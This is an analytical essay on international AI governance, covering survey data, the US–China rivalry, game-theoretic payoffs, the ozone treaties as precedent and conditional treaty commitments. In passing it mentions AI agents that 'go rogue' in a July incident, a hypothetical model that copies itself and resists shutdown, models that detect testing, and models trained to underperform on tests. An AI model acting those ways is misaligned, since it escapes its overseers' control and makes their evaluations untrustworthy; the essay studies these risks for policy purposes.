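If beliefs drive policy in a democracy, voters' beliefs would presumably matter. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 percent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent.

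Public concern about AI is a poor guide to government policy. South Korea had the least worried public in the survey, but it had passed one of the first comprehensive AI laws outside the EU a few months earlier. About half of Australian adults were mainly concerned, but their government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI that December. The US federal government opposed new rules, although the American public was as worried as any in the survey.

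In another Pew survey that year, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, so party politics does not explain the American mismatch. Pew also found that 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. The president's own voters therefore gave him little reason to prefer light rules.

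One explanation is that many people worry about AI but few vote on it, while a few companies care intensely about it. Tech companies and their executives have given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. Public concern has had more effect where the White House has less control. States have passed their own laws, and 99 senators voted to protect the states' power to do so.

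Worried Americans may also want different rules from those that governments discuss at summits. When Pew asked about AI's effects, about half of respondents expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. A law on chatbots for children would address these concerns better than inspections of frontier models. In the 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries surveyed.

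Public and government views of AI seem to match better in China. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population, and the government controls much of what people read about AI. Official enthusiasm could be causing public enthusiasm rather than responding to it.

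Pew also found that a median of 53 percent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. People therefore have the least confidence in the two governments whose agreement matters most. All of these surveys predate the July incident, which may have changed some answers.

### The case that interests produce the beliefs

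Officials may profess whatever beliefs suit their country or their donors. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society, examines the idea that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. He writes that its loudest proponents are AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government money. After the July incident, critics from both parties made a similar charge against the administration. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who dislikes most regulation, blamed "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and government staff. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said Trump had been absent because he thought the companies' owners were on his side.

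AI companies have asked for different things, which makes it harder to argue that the administration only serves their interests. Some of their leaders want binding tests, and the administration has at times placed heavy burdens on the industry. In June Lutnick placed export controls on Anthropic, which led it to withdraw two of its models and in effect created a licensing regime, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A government that only served AI companies would not have done this. But Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the controls may show only that the administration favors some companies over others.

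A belief can also be sincere and correct even if somebody profits from it. To show that interests produced it, a critic would need to find governments that changed their assessment when their interests changed but the evidence didn't. France and Germany come close, since they accepted a warning of catastrophic harm when it required nothing of them and opposed binding rules weeks later. But they never withdrew the warning. Their behavior suggests that interests limit how far governments will act on a belief, which is a weaker claim than that interests create it.

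### The case that beliefs define the interests

A government cannot know whether leading in AI is in its interest without some idea of what the leader would gain. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. What remains is the payoff to a country that races alone. If officials believe it is 4, racing is better whatever the other country does, and they face a prisoner's dilemma. If they believe it is 2, restraint is better as long as the other country also shows it. The second situation is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, also known as a stag hunt. (The payoffs are invented.)

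Graylin thinks American officials have mistaken a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that AI has no finish line, that software and know-how are almost impossible to keep secret, and that export controls have not preserved the American lead. He puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, and adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If he is right, the United States would gain more by spreading AI through its economy than by trying to reach superintelligence first, and its interest in resisting joint rules would largely disappear.

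Officials who believe in a decisive advantage could reply that a small gap makes the race more urgent. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a two-month lead might grow instead of shrinking. Graylin's evidence comes from a period when competitors could copy each new model fairly quickly, so it doesn't rule this out. His 35 years of helping American companies build businesses in China could also color his judgment.

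China's limits on chip purchases offer some evidence that a belief about the race can change what a government wants. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin says this slowed China's own laboratories. A government that expected the next few months to decide the balance of power would probably have bought every chip it could. Chinese leaders seem to value independence from American suppliers more than speed. They might also fear that Washington could cut off the supply again, in which case distrust would explain the decision about as well as their view of AI does.

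### Whether the powers lack only trust

On a third view, governments already share the beliefs that matter. In July 2026, GCSP listed four dangers that worry policymakers in very different political systems: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It also found that agreement on remedies was beginning to form, with several governments or institutions wanting tests before release, prompt reports of serious incidents, and special scrutiny of models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If the major powers agree on this much, distrust is the natural explanation for why they have no treaty. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported in September that analysts saw distrust as the obstacle.

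The two governments clearly distrust each other. In September, American agencies added to earlier accusations of model theft by naming six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, that they said had copied American models through distillation. A Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports but called the accusations unfounded (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

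But the agreement on risks is weaker than GCSP suggests. It says "nobody disputes" the four risks, then concedes that loss of control is the most debated. Much of its evidence also comes from bodies that cannot commit a government. The Chinese testing framework it cites comes from a laboratory in Shanghai and the organization Concordia, the framework from the United Arab Emirates comes from the company G42, and the American bill with a computing threshold was a discussion draft. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the lowest figure in the proposed range. US state laws also differ, with New York requiring notice of an incident within about 72 hours and California normally allowing 15 days.

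The July incident soon tested the claim. Less than three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, GCSP had proposed that critical incidents should include autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm. The White House then finished a framework that did not include public incident reporting. Governments can recognize the same danger and still disagree about how likely it is or how much secrecy to give up to prevent it.

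A lack of trust would be a serious obstacle even if it were the only one. Rivals usually build trust through verification, but Chatham House argues that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. China and the United States also bargain over much more than safety, and China would still want chips even if it trusted the United States completely. The Next Web reported after the May summit that chips and rare earths sat "in the same negotiating folder". The columnist Chen Xia, quoted in Asia Times, expected talks in September to produce only weak clauses on risk because Washington would not ease export controls or share technology. The September agreement was modest.

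GCSP answers some of these objections well. It does not propose a general treaty, and it points out that governments began with narrow, practical measures in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Countries can agree on what an incident report should contain without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The incident channel is a small example, if the two sides can agree on when to use it.

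### Whether only a crisis can remove the barriers

Chatham House is more pessimistic. It expects lasting cooperation only after a crisis, because it thinks the barriers lie in how power and money are distributed. The United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, international bodies cannot force it to, and many poorer countries want access to AI more than they want rules. Regulators also have far fewer resources than the companies. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026, while the EU set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act.

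The July incident did not lead to lasting cooperation, which fits the argument because governments suffered little political damage. But the argument is hard to disprove, since a supporter can always say that an incident that brought no agreement was not serious enough. Some of the barriers have also been weaker than Chatham House implies. The EU began enforcing duties on frontier developers despite the threat of American retaliation, and Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel while their dispute over chips continued.

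Chatham House's explanation also depends on beliefs more than the word "structural" suggests. Chatham House says that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk" and complains that governments no longer share ways of establishing facts. If a crisis led to agreement, it would do so largely by changing estimates of the danger, since it would not in itself give the UN more power or China more chips.

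The new estimates might not lead to cooperation, either. If an American model caused a disaster in Asia, governments there could demand limits on American companies while Washington blamed the users. Each side might then decide it needed better AI of its own for defense. Whether a crisis leads to shared rules would depend partly on who caused it and on whether governments had already worked out a rule they could adopt quickly.

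## Agreeing without settling how much AI matters: the ozone treaties and conditional commitments

In the 1980s governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of valuable chemicals, while they still disagreed about whether CFCs were doing any harm. Companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart under the sun's radiation and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, so the theory implied a danger to every country.

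### Who doubted the danger

When negotiations on limits began in late 1986, no measurements had yet confirmed the theory. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of records showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s, but most researchers treated this "ozone hole" as an anomaly because it did not fit the models.

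Later histories often give the ozone hole a larger role. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes the hole's discovery as the spur for limits on CFCs. The discovery alarmed the public, but by Benedick's account it did not settle the argument among the negotiators.

The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls. According to Benedick, the Community relied largely on data from a few chemical companies, and the Americans once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of one of them, the French firm Atochem. An Indian diplomat told him, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The US government was divided too, and some officials suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Benedick took part in these disputes and may flatter his own side, but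 official documents from the time also record open doubts.

### A framework first, then a modest cut

Thirty-six states met in Vienna in March 1985 and adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (UNEP, 1985), which did not limit CFCs. The parties promised to cooperate on research, and to control activities that altered the ozone layer "should it be found" that these had, or were likely to have, adverse effects. A government that expected no such finding had very little to lose by signing.

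The conference also resolved to keep negotiating on CFCs and to aim for a decision in 1987. Japan declared that governments should wait for a scientific committee's results before deciding whether to continue negotiating, and that each country should choose its own controls. Two and a half years later, Japan signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened for signature.

In the meantime, about 150 scientists from several countries had narrowed the disagreement by producing an assessment of nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick calls such a common body of analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". The ozone treaties therefore show that governments can act without agreeing on how urgent or certain a danger is, at least when they share evidence about it.

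Fifty-five states and the European Community took part in the Montreal conference of September 1987, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut them to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

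The voting rules, set out in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), favored stricter limits. The 50 percent cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to cancel it, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of consumption. Two-thirds of the parties could also tighten the limits, but they needed to account for only half of consumption. Their decision would bind every party, including those that had voted against it. (In an earlier draft from UNEP, parties with half of consumption could have cancelled the cut.)

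| Agreed in | CFC limit for industrial countries | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | none | a theory, with models that disagreed |
| Montreal, 1987 | 1986 level from 1989, 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | an unexplained loss over Antarctica |
| London, 1990 | phase-out by 2000 | measured losses over the northern hemisphere |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | phase-out by 1996 | signs that the London limits were too weak |

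Two weeks after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, an expedition reported high levels of chlorine over Antarctica and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. These findings confirmed the problem and showed that the models behind the Protocol had understated it.

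Governments could respond quickly because they had already scheduled a review for 1990 and further ones at least every four years. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) called the London decision a "dramatic acceleration" of the planned 50 percent cut. Developing countries had until 2010, according to the EPA, the US environmental agency. Governments then brought the date for CFCs forward again in Copenhagen, as Lawrence Hall of Science's *Global Efforts to Recover Ozone* describes.

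### What made it costly to stay out

Reviews help governments that are waiting for evidence, but they give a government that expects little harm no reason to join. The Montreal Protocol gave such governments other reasons. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, and planned to ban imports of products containing them later, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. The Protocol also took effect only after at least 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so no signatory risked limiting its own industry while most of its competitors remained unrestricted.

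Some countries received special terms. Parties could count certain factories already under construction, which suited the Soviet Union's five-year plans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years.

The Montreal Protocol offered poorer countries only a general promise of help, and India attended the talks as an observer. In London in 1990, governments created a fund with up to $240 million for its first three years, and it began work in 1991, according to UNEP. China joined the Protocol that year and India the next. State B in the earlier example, which sees AI as a set of ordinary tools, could be persuaded with money in the same way.

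These measures changed the incentives directly, the approach Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for dangers with an unknown threshold. Ozone turned out to have such a threshold. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, and then the ozone collapsed.

By 2011 the parties had cut their consumption of the controlled chemicals by about 98 percent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). The treaties had reached universal membership in 2009, the first UN treaties to do so, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), found that the peak ozone loss over Antarctica in 2025 was more than 25 percent below the 1990 to 2010 average. The size of the hole also depends on the weather, so a single year is weak evidence, but the smaller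 hole is consistent with a slow recovery.

### Where AI differs

The chemical industry could sell substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified a leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Falkner (2005) describes how the big chemical companies first opposed binding rules, then supported them, and finally competed to sell substitutes. Benedick points out that the 1987 targets were still beyond the best technology available, so companies had plenty left to invent. But they knew they needed a chemical that could cool a refrigerator without harming the ozone layer.

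The equivalent in AI would be a model that is as useful as the best ones but cannot cause severe harm. Nobody knows how to build one. For some abilities it may be impossible, since a model that can find software weaknesses for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

Governments also wanted different things from CFCs than they want from AI. The Europeans were protecting companies and jobs, but no government thought that leadership in refrigerants would decide a war. The ozone talks therefore involved many countries like State B and hardly any like State C, which fears AI but also sees it as a prize. A government that is worried about costs may accept money and a delay, but these probably won't persuade one that expects a decisive advantage.

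Scientists can detect cheating on CFCs by comparing the production and trade that members report with measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air. Inspectors can find a large data center, but they cannot tell from its size what the computers are doing.

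AI also changes much faster than the atmosphere. At the pace the UN panel estimated, the length of the tasks AI agents can handle would double about seven to twelve times between reviews held four years apart. Governments that copied the ozone design would need to meet far more often, or agree in advance on what would make them act.

### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a duty that takes effect only if a defined event or measurement occurs. The Vienna Convention contained a loose one in the phrase "should it be found". For AI, the trigger might be a test showing that a model can copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down, and the duty might be to stop training larger models until outside inspectors approved the developer's safeguards.

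The earlier example shows which governments such a design could persuade. The proposed rule removed a fifth of the risk of a loss of 1,000. Suppose now that the rule applies only after the trigger and that severe harm can't happen before then, so waiting loses no protection. Each government then multiplies the cost of the rule by the chance that it will ever apply.

State B thinks the trigger is 1 percent likely, so its expected cost falls from 2 to 0.02, well below the 0.2 that the protection is worth to it. It refused the original rule but signs this one, and no state has to change its mind about AI.

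State C thinks the trigger is 80 percent likely, so its expected loss from signing falls from 22 to 0.8 × 22 = 17.6. The protection is still worth only 10, so it refuses. It would sign if it thought the trigger was less than about 45 percent likely. But a government values the lead that highly because it expects very powerful AI, which is also why it expects the trigger to occur.

| | A: danger | B: ordinary tools | C: danger and prize |
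|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the trigger | 80% | 1% | 80% |
| Cost if the rule applies | 4.5 | 2 | 22 |
| Expected cost when signing | 3.6 | 0.02 | 17.6 |
| Value of protection when signing | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Decision | signs | signs | refuses |
| Value of protection after the trigger | 12.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Does the rule pay after the trigger? | yes | yes | no |

The last two rows show what happens if the trigger occurs. State B put the chance of severe harm at 0.1 percent and the chance of the trigger at 1 percent, so it must think harm is 10 percent likely once the trigger has occurred. The rule is then worth 0.10 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 to B and costs it only 2, so B has reason to keep its promise. For State C, the chance of harm rises to 6.25 percent and the value of the protection to 12.5, but the rule still costs 22. Even if other countries had persuaded C to sign, it would want to leave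 once the trigger occurred.

The design's most serious weakness is that the country in the lead is the most likely to set off the trigger and has the most to lose by stopping. Verification would help, as it did with the original rule. C would sign the original rule only if inspections brought its chance of losing the lead below 4 percent. For the conditional rule, below 5.25 percent is enough, so inspections could be somewhat weaker. The same inspections would keep C in the agreement after the trigger, because its loss from the rule would then be smaller than the 12.5 it gains in protection.

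Governments would also have to pay in advance for inspectors, records of chip sales and secure access to laboratories, because they cannot create these in the week after a worrying test. State B gains only 0.18 from signing, so it would refuse again if its share of the cost were more than that. State A, which gains 6.4, could easily pay B's share, much as rich countries paid into the ozone fund.

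The assumption that harm comes only after the trigger may also be wrong. B would still sign if only a little more than a tenth of the danger came after the trigger, but the treaty would then do much less for the world's safety. If governments choose a trigger that comes too late, many countries will join the treaty but it will have little effect.

All the parties must therefore agree on how to measure the trigger before they know who will set it off. In Montreal they agreed on a short table that counted each ton of CFC-11 as 1.0, CFC-113 as 0.8 and the most damaging halon as 10. A country that produced 100 tons of CFC-11 and 50 tons of CFC-113 had a total of 100 + 40 = 140, and any official could check the sum. The values were estimates, and the parties agreed to revise them as knowledge improved.

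A test of an AI model is much easier to dispute. The joint tests by national institutes showed that small differences in method can change the results, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a particular test. Governments would have to agree on who runs the test, which tools and how many attempts are allowed, and who decides if two institutes disagree. The US and China still haven't agreed on a threshold for their incident channel, even though an incident that crosses it would only require them to warn each other.

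Reversing the default, as the negotiators did with the 50 percent cut, could reduce the room for argument. The duty would begin on a fixed date unless a panel certified that no model had reached the threshold. A country that opposed the duty would then have to win a vote to stop it, instead of just delaying a vote. State B could accept this if it trusted the panel, since it expects the panel to certify every year that no model has reached the threshold. State C would like it even less than the ordinary version.

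Companies already use conditional commitments. Many developers published frameworks after the Seoul summit that name dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model acquires them. But the company usually runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the promise. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates a conditional duty that is legally binding. France and Germany accepted the threshold when their companies were below it, much as State B signs because it does not expect the duty to apply. Outside the EU, governments have not signed a comparable commitment with one another.

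### Agreeing on a practice for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" in 1995 for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Judges with different philosophies, for instance, can reach the same verdict. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in 2021. They proposed that researchers worried about present harms, such as discrimination, and researchers worried about more advanced future systems cooperate on policies that both groups wanted.

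The same approach could work for governments. They could have different reasons to pass a law that makes AI companies protect their model weights from theft. A government that fears AI would want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, one that sees AI as a prize would want to keep its lead, and one that sees AI as ordinary software would want to protect its companies' property. All three could pass the law without telling each other how likely they think a catastrophe is.

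The ozone treaties also benefited from supporters having different motives. Some governments wanted to prevent cancer, poorer countries wanted money and technology, and chemical companies came to want a market for their new products. Dialogue Earth argues that as substitutes appeared, the case for action depended less on scientific certainty and more on economic benefits.

An agreement between countries that disagree about how much AI matters needs to commit them to a specific practice. The G20's Carolina Principles don't, so the United States and the EU can approve the same clause on existing law and then do opposite things. The network of national testing institutes is a better example, because the staff run the same tests whether their government fears AI or only wants reliable measurements for industry.

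Officials run into trouble when the practice becomes burdensome or a new case arises, because they then have to ask what the rule is for and have no shared answer. If protecting model weights meant a ban on releasing them, the government that feared terrorists might accept it, while the one that saw ordinary software would object that open models help its economy. Similarly, Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons does not specify whether AI may recommend a target. Agreements without a shared theory are therefore most useful for practices that are well defined and easy to follow. They are less suited to a limit on frontier development, which would be burdensome and is not well defined.

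### Several national approaches

Some writers would give up on common rules. *AI's greatest risk* (Inquirer, 2025), by a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a unified framework for AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary". The scholar argues that governments now compete to define the risk, because whoever gets their definition accepted as scientific consensus gains power over the rules. On this view, conferences that identify shared dangers do not lead to cooperation. The article instead proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different approaches and see which works.

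The argument explains some of the suspicion at the summits well. Its description of the United States as stressing existential risk from frontier models was already out of date in September 2025, seven months after Vance's speech in Paris. But the American shift rather supports the scholar's point, since a framework built around the 2023 American definition would have lost its main sponsor within two years.

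Zeng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion two months later. They see fragmentation as an obstacle to cooperation and want a framework centered on the UN, because one country's rules cannot effectively constrain a technology that crosses borders. Both texts come from institutions based in China, so foreign governments should be careful about assuming that China has a single view.

Different national rules amount to an agreement only if something connects them. One possibility is mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the other's tests or certificates as good enough. The ozone negotiators used a form of this when they allowed members to keep trading with a country outside the Protocol if the members found that it met the same limits.

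Governments could accept each other's measurements of AI models while deciding for themselves which models to allow. If a British institute measured a model's hacking ability, Japan and the EU could both accept the score, even if the EU judged it too high and Japan allowed the model. The model would need only one test, and the governments would not have to agree on how much AI matters.

Existing arrangements for recognition are limited. Under the EU's AI Act, testing bodies in other countries can certify high-risk products if their governments have an agreement with the EU, but this does not cover the Act's duties for the most capable models. California can accept AI incident reports made under federal rules instead of requiring its own, if it judges those rules equivalent. Recognition has been slow even between friendly governments. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept each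 other's inspections of drug factories, but that part of the agreement took almost two decades to work.

Recognition can also lower standards. If every government accepts every other's certificates, developers will go to the most lenient tester. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) favor several overlapping institutions but warn of a similar problem: dissatisfied countries shop for the forum that suits them or set up rivals to it. They also expect gaps and duplicated work, and want governments to agree on shared principles from the start. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing on a minimum standard for tests, but they turned to recognition to avoid that kind of negotiation.

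The comparison with laboratories is weakest for the most severe risks. If one country's rules for hiring software turn out badly, its own job applicants suffer and other countries can learn from the mistake. A country whose lax rules allowed an engineered disease or an uncontrollable system would harm people everywhere, including in countries with strict rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues drew a similar line between using AI and developing it. Governments can therefore experiment separately with AI in hospitals, banks and schools, but experimenting with frontier development puts other countries at risk without their consent.
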